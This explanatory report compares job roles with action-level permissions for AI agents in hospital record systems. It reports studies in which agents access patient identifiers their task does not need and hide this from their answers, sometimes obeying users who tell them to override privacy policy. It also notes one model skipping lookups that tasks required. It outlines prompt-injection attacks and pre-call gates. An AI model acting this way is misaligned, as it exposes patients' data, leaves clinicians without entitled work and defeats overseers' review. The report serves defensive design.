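# Action-Level Permissions Versus Job Roles for AI Agents in Clinical Software

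## How clinical software decides who may do what

Access control determines which people and programs may perform which operations on which data. In hospitals and clinics, it governs the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which staff keep patient records and place orders. EHRs commonly use role-based access control (RBAC), which grants access by job, so nurses and pharmacists each get the access their work requires. RBAC was developed around human employees, but hospitals have begun to give access to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over several steps by calling software tools. A hospital can assign an agent a job role, as it would a new employee, or it can use action-level scoping, which allows the agent a short list of named actions, with limits on each, and denies everything else.

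An EHR holds each patient's diagnoses, allergies, medication list, laboratory results, scans, clinicians' notes, appointments and bills. Much clinical work also happens inside it. When a doctor enters an order for a drug, the pharmacy starts to prepare it, and when a clerk moves an appointment, someone's clinic list changes. So a permission, the right to perform one kind of operation on one kind of data or object, can cover ordering, signing and sending as well as reading. The largest vendor is Epic. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), it has 43.7% of the acute-care EHR market, and the company claims more than 3,700 hospitals and more than 325 million patients with records in its software.

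### From user to role to record

When a nurse opens a patient's latest potassium result, the login has already identified them. The software looks up their current role, checks whether it includes viewing laboratory results, and only then fetches the number.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, gave this chain a formal description while working at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body. Their unit is the transaction, a procedure together with the data it works on. "Read" alone does not qualify, but "read savings file" does. A role is a set of transactions: a doctor's includes entering a diagnosis and prescribing medicine, and a pharmacist's includes dispensing drugs but not prescribing them. Three rules connect a user *s* to a transaction *t*:

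1. The user must have an active role. If *s* can execute *t*, then AR(*s*), the role *s* is using now, is not empty.
2. The active role must be open to that user: AR(*s*) ⊆ RA(*s*), where RA(*s*) is the set of roles the administrator has authorised for *s*.
3. The transaction must belong to the active role. If *s* can execute *t*, then *t* ∈ TA(AR(*s*)), where TA(*r*) is the set of transactions authorised for role *r*.

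The third rule is an "only if" condition, so, as Ferraiolo and Kuhn point out, holding a role does not guarantee that a user can run every transaction in it. They give the example of a trainee who holds the Supervisor role but can use only some of its transactions. A role in this scheme sets the most its holder may do, and an organisation may add tighter limits.

Role-based access control allows fine-grained permissions. Ferraiolo and Kuhn compare a bank teller who records a deposit with an accounting supervisor who corrects one. Both need the same read and write access to the same files, but they run different procedures, which write different values to the log. A system that controlled only reading and writing could not distinguish between them. Roles grow large because jobs involve many transactions and because roles can contain other roles. In the paper's hospital example, the Intern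 role has all the permissions of the Healer role plus others, and the Doctor role adds more to those of the Intern role.

Hospitals settled on roles because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. A nurse may go from a medication round to a patient's fall to a relative's call within ten minutes, and no administrator can approve each chart as the nurse needs it. Even setting permissions once per person takes a lot of work. A hypothetical hospital with 5,000 staff and 300 types of transaction would need 1.5 million yes-or-no settings if it set each person's permissions individually. With 60 roles, it would need 18,000, plus a role assignment for each employee.

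Ferraiolo and Kuhn observe that the contents of a role change slowly, so the administrator's routine work is reduced to adding people who join, moving those who change jobs and removing those who leave. For an organisation with high staff turnover, they call a role-based policy "the only logical choice". Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn (1995) likewise recommend the approach because it "greatly simplifies management of authorization". On its page *Role Based Access Control (RBAC) and Role Based Security*, NIST attributes the model's later dominance to the same reduction in administrative work. Vendors including IBM and Siemens began to build products on the model in 1994, and it became a US industry standard in 2004. These arguments all concern administrative work, and none depends on a role matching what a person is doing at a given moment.

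Predefined roles will sometimes block a clinician who needs a record immediately, so hospital software commonly offers an emergency override known as "break the glass." The clinician can open the record anyway, usually after giving a reason, and the software logs the access for later review. The override lets a hospital keep its roles somewhat tighter than it could if they had to cover every emergency.

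### Least privilege

Roles are meant to serve the principle of least privilege, which is older than RBAC. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic wording as one of eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. It says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage an accident or error can do. It adds that fewer privileged programs then interact, which makes unintended uses less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

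Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles apply to any scheme that names permitted actions. Under fail-safe defaults, a system denies all access except what it lists as permitted. A mistake in such a list tends to block a legitimate user, who soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let somebody through, which may never be discovered in normal use. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, so Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

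Their airline example shows how fine-grained a permission can be. A reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for people whose names the clerk can supply, but may not print the list of everyone with a reservation. The airline withholds this action so that a police request for a passenger list reaches the right level of management. The clerk's permission therefore limits both the type of action and its arguments, which in this case must be names the clerk already has.

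In 1992 Ferraiolo and Kuhn restated the 1975 principle of least privilege for roles. An organisation identifies the user's job, determines the minimum set of privileges for that job, and restricts the user to those. The wording hardly changes, but "job" now means a person's duties in an organisation, whereas in the 1975 version, which covers programs as well as people, it can mean something as small as one run of one program. A nurse needs far more permissions for a year of shifts than for any single task, so a hospital that grants the minimum set for the year satisfies least privilege only in the 1992 sense.

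### The minimum necessary standard

A related US rule, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), protects health information that can identify a person, called protected health information (PHI). It binds "covered entities", which include most hospitals, clinics and health insurers. *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), explains that covered entities must take reasonable steps to limit the PHI they use, disclose or request to the minimum necessary for the purpose.

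The regulation bases access on classes of staff. Its section *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* requires a covered entity to identify the persons or classes of persons in its workforce who need PHI for their duties. For each, the entity must name the categories of information needed and any conditions on access, and make reasonable efforts to limit access accordingly. It may not use an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify the whole record as reasonably necessary. In practice, access to the whole record is not hard to justify for clinical staff. HHS gives the example of a hospital policy that lets doctors, nurses and others involved in treatment see the entire record as needed, provided the policy states and justifies this. HHS adds, "Case-by-case review of each use is not required."

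HIPAA's minimum necessary standard exempts only some sharing of information for treatment, though people often summarise it as exempting treatment altogether. The exemption covers disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, and a provider's requests for them, as when a hospital sends a chart to an outside specialist. Other exemptions cover disclosures to the patient, uses the patient has authorised and uses that other laws require. HHS's *FAQ 208* states that uses of PHI for treatment inside the organisation are not exempt. However, it gives the organisation wide discretion, and expressly allows role-based policies that open entire records to staff for treatment.

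A hospital's own AI agent that reads charts to help with treatment therefore falls under the standard, but a broad role may well satisfy it. The regulation refers to persons in a workforce, wording that fits an agent awkwardly. It allows a hospital to write a separate, much narrower policy for an agent, covering two or three categories of information instead of the whole chart, but does not clearly require one.

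### How an agent uses the record

Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, a post for the trade association of EHR developers, describe an agent as working in a loop. It makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and revises the plan until it finishes the job, passes it to a person, or halts. In their example of a colonoscopy referral, a generative assistant might draft the scheduling message, while an agent could identify the eligible patient, verify the required information, make contact, offer slots, book one and trigger the preparation instructions, with no person involved unless it flags a problem.

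An agent acts through tools, which are functions it can call, such as "search laboratory results" or "create draft order". Developers describe each tool to the model in text. To use one, the model writes a request that names the tool and fills in the arguments, such as a patient's number and the name of a test. Because the model has no direct access to the record, ordinary software around it sends the request to the EHR with a credential, then adds the answer to the model's input, where it shapes the next request. The EHR checks the credential but has no access to the reasoning behind the request. If the credential carries a nurse's role, any request that the role allows will normally succeed, whether or not the task called for it.

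For example, a clinic might deploy a refill agent to handle requests for repeat prescriptions. The agent reads the patient's medication list and relevant laboratory results, then drafts a repeat prescription. A clinician checks the draft and either signs it or declines to.

Suppose a patient takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can raise potassium and affect the kidneys. The agent might use one tool to fetch the medication list, confirm the drug and dose, and then use a second tool to fetch the latest potassium and kidney results. If the results are recent and normal, it uses a third tool to create the draft. If the last test is two years old, it stops and passes the request to a nurse. Leaving the signature to a clinician follows the separation-of-duties rule that Ferraiolo and Kuhn discuss, under which no one person may both initiate and authorise a payment.

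Agents are harder to supervise than people because, as Roberts and Kowalczyk point out, their steps go by faster than anyone can watch. Supervisors therefore have to rely on the log. Essentially every certified EHR product already keeps an audit log, but the usual entry shows who accessed which record and when. Roberts and Kowalczyk argue that for agents, the log must record a sequence from which someone can reconstruct the whole path.

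### What agents do in EHRs in late 2026

Epic has three built-in agents: Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing staff. Much of their work is reading and drafting. Art summarises charts before a visit, listens to the consultation and drafts the note for the clinician to review, while Penny helps with coding, insurers' prior approvals and appeals against denied claims. In August, Hughes reported in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (2026) that Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to go live with Ergo Visit, which compiles information from the record and elsewhere into summaries for outpatient clinicians. Emmie can also change appointments, and by March 2026 patients at Ochsner had used it to reschedule more than 14,900 of them, according to Epic figures in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents*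 (2026).

The same March announcement introduced Agent Factory, a platform on which health systems build, run and monitor their own agents. Staff use a visual builder to create agents without writing code and to add local policies and knowledge bases. Early adopters were using it by August, and Epic plans wide availability in 2027. According to Epic, ECU Health has built an agent that summarises requests to its transfer centre and saves an estimated 20 hours a week. Phil Lindemann, Epic's vice president of data and research, told MedCity News that customers could deploy such workflows "across the entire system" within existing guardrails and controls. In the same article, Adam Farren, who runs the rival vendor Canvas Medical, praised the approach but doubted that hospitals were ready for it. He thought they should start with narrow agents because complex workflows create more opportunities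 for error.

Amazon's Connect Health service, which connects to Epic, now has generally available agents that manage appointments, refill prescriptions and reset patient-portal passwords, so the refill agent has commercial counterparts (Pennic, 2026, *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access*, reported in November). In October, Epic announced Connectors, which let its own agents retrieve information and perform tasks in third-party applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*).

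Deans (2026) reports in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* that Epic also plans to let outside agents connect to its software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI applications to tools and data. Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's relations with third parties, did not specify which clinical and administrative functions those connections would expose. At the same event, Brendan Keeler, a consultant on health-data exchange, argued that "MCP is just an API", an ordinary programming interface, and would be subject to whatever limits the EHR sets on it. Keeler said that where a function is missing, developers have a reason to let software operate the screens instead, since that can sometimes reach more of a workflow. Such software generally needs a user account, which comes with a role.

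## Why a job role gives an agent more than its task needs

A job role grants permissions for everything its holder may have to do, but an AI agent usually needs only a small part of them for its task. The rest are its surplus permissions. How far they extend, and who appears to have used them, depends on whether the agent borrows a clinician's login, runs under a service account, or has its own identity with a role attached.

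### Borrowed logins, service accounts and agents' own identities

OpenAI's Epic plugin connects ChatGPT to a hospital's patient records through the user's own Epic account. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, users who sign in can ask about any patient whose chart they are already allowed to open. The connection is currently read-only, so it cannot place orders, change the record or message patients. It also cannot override Epic's restrictions on particular charts. The hospital approves the types of data that the plugin can reach through FHIR, the standard that divides health records into typed resources and defines operations on them.

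The assistant can do only what both the clinician's role and the hospital's list of approved reads allow, so it has no write permissions. But this limit is the same for every question. When a clinician asks about one potassium result, the assistant could also fetch notes and diagnoses for every other patient whose chart that clinician can open. OpenAI tells users to "use only the patient information needed for the task" and relies on them to comply.

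US certification rules, which Epic quotes in its developer guidelines, require an EHR to check each user against a unique identifier. When an agent uses a doctor's login, that identifier is the doctor's, so the audit log shows that the doctor opened a result at 10:02 even if the agent requested it. Outside apps register with Epic under their own client numbers, so the EHR can distinguish an app's requests from the doctor's, but a reviewer can do so only if the log records the number. An agent that operates the screens inside a doctor's session has no separate client number to log.

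A service account belongs to software rather than a person. Vital's *Epic on FHIR Integration Guide*, for hospitals installing the company's patient-facing software, shows how to set one up. An administrator links the app to a "background service user" and gives that user a list of security points, which are Epic's individual permissions. Vital's typical list has fourteen, including patient search, results review, notes, medications and order review. The *Bulk Data Access IG* from HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR, describes a similar arrangement for software that may run autonomously, with no user approving its access at the time.

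In this case the background user appears in the log. When the developer Josh Mandel inspected one of his own app's credentials, its owner appeared as a practitioner with the username "USCDIFHIR", and another developer confirmed that this was expected (Mandel (2022), in *Epic backend services*). Such an entry does not identify the clinician the software was working for, or the agent if several share the account. In July 2026 guidance on agent permissions, Microsoft warns that shared secrets "erase accountability" and make it slow to revoke access.

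Microsoft recommends the remaining arrangement, in which each agent has a dedicated identity, a stated purpose and a named human owner. The log can then record the agent, the role it used, the record it touched, the action it took, the person it acted for and a number linking the entry to the original tool call. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026), a study of medical agents, recommends also logging the task and the purpose of each call. These details make the log far more useful to an investigator, but an agent that signs in under its own name as a medical assistant can still do whatever a medical assistant can.

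Hospitals do not always choose among these arrangements deliberately. Imprivata, which sells access-management software, commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 250 US healthcare leaders who oversee identity security or AI strategy. *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 72% said AI tools or agents go into use without formal IT approval "at least occasionally". *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives the 72% figure but omits "at least occasionally", which makes a practice that may be rare at many hospitals sound routine.

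In the same survey, 37% of respondents described an ad hoc or unapproved approach to giving agents identities and permissions. Only 17% thought existing identity systems would work without adaptation. Another 48% thought their approach was mostly sufficient but needed adapting, about 20% wanted dedicated agent identities within existing systems, and 12% wanted a new class of identity, according to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026).

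Imprivata has a commercial interest in these answers, since in March it launched a product for managing the identities of AI agents (Imprivata, 2026). But other surveys also found unapproved tools. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 70% of 151 health leaders had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge. In a January survey by Wolters Kluwer (2026), 40% of health professionals and administrators had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work, and nearly 20% had used one. None of these figures shows how many agents hold a role in an EHR. But IT doesn't set up accounts for tools it doesn't know about, so these tools most likely run on the access of whoever installed them.

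An agent that uses a person's access can keep it after that person leaves the job. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how an AI note-taker joined an Ontario hospital's online meeting about liver patients in September 2024. It needed no EHR role to get in, because it used the personal calendar of a physician who had left fifteen months earlier but was still on the recurring invitation. The note-taker transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, twelve of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

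### The surplus in a well-designed role

Even a carefully designed role leaves a surplus. Suppose a job consists of tasks *t₁* to *tₙ*, and N(*t*) is the set of permissions that task *t* needs. The smallest role that allows someone to do the whole job is the union of those sets:

R = N(*t₁*) ∪ N(*t₂*) ∪ … ∪ N(*tₙ*)

While the holder works on task *t*, the surplus is everything in the role that *t* does not need:

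S(*t*) = R \ N(*t*)

Some permissions can do more damage than others, so each permission *p* gets a severity weight *w*(*p*). The weighted size of the surplus is the sum of those weights:

W(*t*) = Σ *w*(*p*), over every *p* in S(*t*)

A role gives an agent no surplus permissions only if the agent's task needs everything the job needs. Adding a task to the job can expand the role's permissions but doesn't change what the other tasks need, so their surplus either grows or stays the same. The surplus is small when all the tasks use nearly the same permissions, but clinical jobs mix reading, recording, booking and messaging, so their tasks overlap only in part.

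Real roles often grant more than this minimum. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first use only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. Instead of redesigning the role, the team grants broader access than it intended.

To show how the sums work for the refill agent, the table below gives an illustrative role for a medical assistant, a member of clinic staff who prepares patients for visits and handles routine requests. The weights of 3, 2 and 1, from highest risk to lowest, come from *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), which applies them to the permissions of a fictional company. Assigning the weights to clinical permissions is a matter of judgement.

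| Permission in the role | Weight | Does the refill agent need it? |
|---|---|---|
| View medication list | 1 | Yes |
| View laboratory results | 1 | Yes |
| Create draft prescription | 2 | Yes |
| View contact details | 1 | No |
| View problem list | 1 | No |
| View clinicians' notes | 2 | No |
| Search for patients by name | 2 | No |
| Record vital signs | 2 | No |
| Book and cancel appointments | 2 | No |
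| Edit medication and allergy lists | 3 | No |
| Send messages to patients | 3 | No |
| Send records to outside organisations | 3 | No |

The role has twelve permissions with a total weight of 23. The refill agent needs three, with a total weight of 4. The nine it doesn't need have a total weight of 19, or 83% of the role's total, and include the three with the highest weight.

A different set of weights gives a similar answer. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering (changing settings or other people's access). If every action that changes or sends something counts as a write, the role totals 24 and the surplus is again 19, or 79%. A clinic whose role has fewer permissions would get a lower figure. In Noyan's test on office tasks, role limits alone removed 27.9% of the weighted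 exposure from granting every permission.

These sums leave out the number of patients. Parkinson and colleagues treat a permission as an operation paired with a resource, so reading one patient's results and reading another's are two permissions. Counted this way, the medical assistant's role in a hypothetical clinic with 8,000 patients contains 12 × 8,000 = 96,000 permissions, and one refill needs three of them.

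Adding up weights also misses the risk of combining permissions. Parkinson and colleagues discuss the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources and can send information out. The danger comes from the combination, so assessing each permission separately won't reveal it. With its three permissions, the refill agent reads private data and may read an untrusted message from a patient, but it cannot send anything outside the clinic. The full role gives it the whole trifecta, because it can also message patients and send records elsewhere.

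### How much of their access people use

Measurements from general computing suggest that people and programs use little of the access they hold. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting service, which found that 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. Neither figure applies directly to a hospital, where a nurse may need a permission only once a year, but urgently.

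A job role can also give too little access. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined access logs from a hospital whose staff could go beyond their normal access through an exception mechanism. Staff used it so often and so widely that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered those uses exceptions. The normal access rules were evidently too narrow for the work. But a role that is too narrow for a job can still be much too broad for any one task. A nurse may have dozens of permissions that are irrelevant to the patient at hand and lack the one needed to open that patient's chart.

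Some hospitals have openly accepted giving users more access than their work requires. *Everything's so Role-Specific* (Ahlness, Orlander and colleagues, 2023) describes the older record system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), in which nearly any user could see all clinical data. Permission to order drugs and tests depended on broad categories such as nurse, clerk or pharmacist. The VA relied on audits of user activity to discourage misuse.

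### Why the same surplus is riskier in an agent

A medical assistant has these extra permissions on every shift, usually without harm. The main difference with an agent in the same role is that an outsider can exploit them more easily. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority gets it to misuse that authority. Language models are prone to this because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text and can't reliably tell the two apart.

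A patient's refill request could contain an instruction, perhaps in white text, to send the full chart to an outside address. If an agent whose role includes sending records follows the instruction, the EHR will accept its request, which carries a valid credential. An agent with only the three permissions it needs might also be fooled, but the EHR would reject its request.

Attackers have reportedly used this method outside healthcare. Parkinson and colleagues cite a malicious instruction in a public code repository that led a coding agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. In their own example, an agent needs only two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues. But a common type of GitHub access token (a credential that software sends with each request) gives it roughly 40 tools, including 16 with write access, and they work on all the repositories open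 to that user.

Experts Bettelheim cites say an outsider could take over a hospital agent that works under a physician and use it to look up sensitive information. Deceptive emails fool people too, so the difference between agents and human staff is partly one of degree. But most medical assistants would find it odd if someone requesting a refill asked for the whole chart. And an attacker who finds wording that works on one copy of a model can try it at every clinic that uses the same model.

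Agents are also harder to hold accountable, though this matters less than it first appears. The VA's older system relied on staff fearing they would be caught if they snooped. Parkinson and colleagues observe that an agent "has no fear of audit", so a hospital cannot count on the audit log to restrain it. But an agent has no curiosity about a neighbour's diagnosis, which removes one familiar reason for misusing broad access. Audits also do little to prevent honest mistakes, whether by staff or by agents.

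A borrowed login makes it harder to establish who was responsible after something goes wrong, because the clinician's name appears beside steps the clinician never saw. Microsoft describes investigations that stall because the logs show which tool ran but not who authorised it or under what role. Giving each agent a named owner and a separate identity would fix much of this without changing the role.

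An agent's speed increases the damage when something goes wrong. At one chart a minute, a person would need about 133 hours to go through the hypothetical clinic's 8,000 patients, while an agent making one request a second would need a little over two. Hospitals have long run software this fast, such as the programs that file laboratory results, but conventional software repeats the calls its programmers wrote, so its unused permissions generally stay unused unless it has a bug or someone breaks in. An agent chooses its calls as it goes, so it might use any permission it holds. A cap on requests per minute would slow the damage whatever the agent's role.

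How many patients an agent can reach depends on the type of account it uses. With a borrowed login, it can in principle reach only the patients the login's owner can, though it gets through them faster. A service account with access across the organisation can cover more patients than any single clinician would treat. Vital, for example, asks hospitals to give its background user "system-level access" because its software has to serve patients across the organisation.

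### Making roles as small as tasks

A defender of roles can answer that this is an argument against large roles, and that hospitals can create small ones. Microsoft advises organisations to design roles for their agents around discrete tasks, such as "Create a draft ticket", instead of teams or organisation charts. A hospital could define a "refill drafting" role with only the three permissions the agent needs. R would then equal N(*t*), the nine surplus permissions in the table would disappear, and the hospital could keep its existing access-control software.

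A narrow role largely works for an agent that does one predictable task, because a role with only three permissions is already close to action-level scoping. Problems begin when a hospital has many agents, or when an agent's needs change from one request to the next.

Making roles narrower means having more of them, and somebody has to define, assign and update each one. The VA ran into this problem when it replaced its older system with a commercial EHR from Cerner, in which a single site could have 200 roles. Ahlness and colleagues conducted 111 interviews with 26 clinicians and staff at the first hospital to switch. Some nurses could no longer order flu shots but could submit orders for narcotics, which staff later traced to wrong role assignments. The system listed one newly hired nurse as a physician. Another nurse coordinated a specialty service, which none of the available roles fit,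 and received the roles of an ordinary clinic nurse, which did not cover the work.

That was one hospital in a difficult transition, and many of the faults came from assigning the wrong role, which can also happen with large roles. Still, more roles mean more chances to pick the wrong one. The problem also appeared in a much smaller real system. In *A Case Study in Access Control Requirements for a Health Information System*, Evered and Bogeholz (2004) tried to work out the minimum rights for each of its users. The resulting rules were very complex, and the fixed lists of permitted operations that such software generally supported could not express them easily or clearly.

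Setting permissions task by task was impractical for people, but Noyan argues that it is feasible for agents. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so a program could select the permissions in a fraction of a second. If that works, a hospital would not need to maintain hundreds of small roles by hand, but it would then be setting permissions for each task and would have little use for fixed roles.

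The permissions a task needs also vary from run to run. When an out-of-date test sends a refill request to a nurse, the refill agent doesn't need its permission to create a draft. If a recent result is abnormal, the agent might need the clinicians' notes to see whether someone has already dealt with it. A role without access to the notes fails on some requests, but adding it gives most runs access they don't need. A role built for a task is again a union, this time of what all the task's possible runs require. Parkinson and colleagues make the same point about general-purpose agents, whose needs can change partway through a task as new subgoals emerge. An assistant like OpenAI's plugin, which answers whatever a clinician asks, has no single task for a role to fit.

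Even a perfect "refill drafting" role does not limit the agent to one patient. An administrator sets up an ordinary role before any request arrives, so the role cannot specify whose results the agent may read. In the clinic with 8,000 patients, the role's three permissions amount to 24,000 when counted per patient, but each refill needs only three. To close that gap, the software must limit the arguments of each call, such as the patient's number, which it can do only once it has the request. For similar reasons, Microsoft recommends not only small roles but also limits on which data an agent can reach, lists of approved tools, extra privileges that expire when the workflow ends, and a fresh check by each downstream system on every call.

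## What agents do with access their task does not need

Surplus permissions would matter less if agents did not use them. In 2026, several research groups tested whether agents choose only the calls they need. One of their papers, *Accessed, never disclosed*, published in November, used clinical tasks and patient records.

### Looking up identities for tasks that don't need them

The researchers gave each agent three tools. One returned clinical information and another returned laboratory results, both with names and dates removed. The third, an identity tool, returned ten kinds of identifier, including the patient's name, date of birth, phone number and social security number. Its description marked it as restricted and listed the purposes that justified using it.

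Five of the nine tasks needed only clinical data: judging blood-sugar control, staging kidney disease, adjusting diabetes drugs, estimating cardiovascular risk and checking for drug interactions. The other four, such as verifying a date of birth or looking up a record number, needed an identifier. So any use of the identity tool on the five clinical tasks was unnecessary.

All 100 patients were synthetic. The researchers replaced their identifiers with marker values that looked like ordinary names and numbers but that a program could search for. Each trial had two phases. The agent first decided which tools to call, then wrote its answer from what they returned, with no further calls allowed. The researchers could therefore tell from the tool log whether the agent had obtained the markers, and from a search of the answer whether it had disclosed them.

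Take *N* trials on the clinical tasks. Let *n₁₁* be the number in which the agent called the identity tool and a marker appeared in its answer, and *n₁₀* the number in which it called the tool but no marker appeared. Then:

Invocation rate = (*n₁₀* + *n₁₁*) / *N*

Silent access rate = *n₁₀* / *N*

If an agent called the identity tool in 20 of 100 trials and a marker appeared in eight of those 20 answers, its invocation rate would be 20% and its silent access rate 12%. The search for markers could miss a paraphrased identifier, so the silent access rate is an upper bound.

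The researchers also tested four levels of standing instructions for the agent: urging it to gather everything with every tool, not mentioning privacy, asking it to avoid identifiers unless strictly necessary, and, at the strictest level, setting out a hospital policy based on HIPAA's minimum necessary standard. The user's request came in seven framings. One was plain, and the other six added pressure through claimed authority, a required format, urgency or an attempt to override the rules. Crossing these conditions gave 22,000 trials per model for each set of wordings. Three models ran with five sets each, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ran with one each because of cost, for a total of 374,000 trials.

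The table gives results for the five clinical tasks as originally worded. The first two columns of figures exclude trials in which the agent was urged to use every tool, because an agent that did so was following instructions.

| Model | Invocation rate | Silent access rate | Silent access rate under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
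| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Six of the seven framings put some pressure on the agent, so these figures do not estimate everyday behaviour. On plain requests, DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS called the identity tool in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials. When the user claimed without evidence that the access was already approved, they called it in 43% to 76% of trials.

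Either privacy instruction reduced silent access on plain requests to zero for all three models. Under the strictest policy, all remaining silent access came from requests that tried to override the policy. In these cases, the model has to follow either the policy or the user's claim of approval, which it cannot verify. In one trial, Qwen3.6-Plus wrote in its reasoning that the policy restricted the tool, then treated the user's instruction as overriding the policy. Its answer contained no identifiers, so a reviewer who read only the answer would have found nothing wrong. Depending on the model, 48% to 93% of the unnecessary calls under the strictest policy left no marker in the answer.

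Claude Opus 4.8 made no unnecessary calls in 14,000 trials, even with instructions urging it to use every tool. Under those instructions, GPT-5.5 called the identity tool in 20.9% of trials, but it never did so when given either privacy instruction. Some models can therefore avoid nearly all unnecessary calls in this setting, though the researchers tested each of these two models in only one run and with different reasoning settings from the others.

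Under the plain request to avoid identifiers unless strictly necessary, Claude Opus 4.8 also left out 15.4% of the identity calls that the other four tasks required, or roughly 300 in 2,000 trials. A clerk who asked such an agent to confirm a date of birth would sometimes get no answer. A hospital that counted only unnecessary calls would miss these omissions and find no errors.

The unnecessary lookups did not clearly improve the answers. GPT-5.4 graded a sample of answers for completeness on a four-point scale, without being shown which agents had used the identity tool. Average scores hardly differed between those that had and those that hadn't. A second model's grades agreed only modestly with GPT-5.4's, so a small benefit is possible.

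### Checking each call before it runs

The same researchers tested three gates, which are checks outside the agent that allow or block a tool call before it runs. They ran each gate on the same 5,188 identity calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy, of which 1,356 were unnecessary and 3,832 necessary. In the self-check, DeepSeek judged its own proposals, and in the cross-check, Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. The third gate, a fixed rule, used no model and allowed a call only if the type of task required an identifier.

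| Gate | Silent access rate | Unnecessary calls allowed | Necessary calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.72% | 100% | 0% |
| Self-check | 0.02% | 0.885% | 1.253% |
| Cross-check | 0% | 0% | 0.574% |
| Fixed rule | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 3.72% starting point is higher than DeepSeek's 2.2% in the earlier table because this test used a different mix of framings and wordings, so the two figures are not comparable. The self-check let through 12 unnecessary calls and blocked 48 necessary ones, while the cross-check let through none and blocked 22. DeepSeek rejected nearly all of the unnecessary calls it had proposed. When checking calls, it had a narrower question to answer and an explicit rule for answering it, although it still saw the user's request. All 12 unnecessary calls it let through came from requests that told it to ignore the privacy rules.

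These results are a best case. The researchers gave the gates the same rule they had used to label calls as necessary or unnecessary, so the fixed rule could hardly fail. A hospital would have to write its own rule, and its staff might disagree about the hard cases. The researchers assigned the labels themselves, without clinician review. They used only two of the framings to test whether the gates blocked necessary calls, and they did not test what an agent would do after a refusal, such as retry or look for another route.

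Other limits apply to the whole study. The tools were simulations that answered every request, but a real EHR would refuse some. Identifiers sat in one tool and clinical facts in the others, but a real clinical note often contains the patient's name, so blocking the identifier tool would not hide the name from the agent. All the pressure came from the user's request. The study did not test instructions hidden in a document or message that the agent reads, which is how an outsider would most likely attack a refill agent.

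Even so, the fixed rule suggests a simpler option than a gate, which is to leave out the identity tool when a hospital already knows that an agent only does clinical reasoning. The researchers recommend this wherever software can tell the types of task apart. They would keep model-based gates for cases where the purpose has to be inferred from free text.

### Ordinary requests and spare tools

Agents also make unnecessary tool calls when nobody is pressuring them. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 720 ordinary requests in eight areas, including healthcare and banking. Each agent had six tools that read private data, which in healthcare covered appointments, records, prescriptions, laboratory results, insurance and referrals. Two annotators identified the smallest set of tools that would satisfy a literal reading of each request.

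On average, the agents called 1.72 times the minimum number of tools, or about 0.7 extra calls per request. In healthcare the ratio was 1.53. Wording made the biggest difference. The agents kept almost exactly to the minimum when a request was precise, but made about 2.7 times the minimum number of calls when it was vague. Annotators judged 340 of the extra calls from the user's point of view and considered 71.2% unwanted and only 11.8% wanted, so the literal standard is strict and may count some welcome calls as extra.

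These agents look much less restrained than those that received plain requests in *Accessed, never disclosed*, probably in part because the identity tool in that study carried a warning in its description and the clinical tasks were specific. An ordinary tool for reading notes or referrals carries no such warning, and most of the unneeded access in a medical assistant's role is to tools of this kind.

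Zhang and colleagues suggest a simple model of the behaviour. Suppose an agent estimates that a tool has probability θ of being needed. Calling it needlessly costs *c⁺* and leaving it out when it is needed costs *c⁻*. The expected cost of calling is (1 − θ)*c⁺* and the expected cost of leaving it out is θ*c⁻*, so the agent should call the tool whenever:

θ > *c⁺* / (*c⁺* + *c⁻*)

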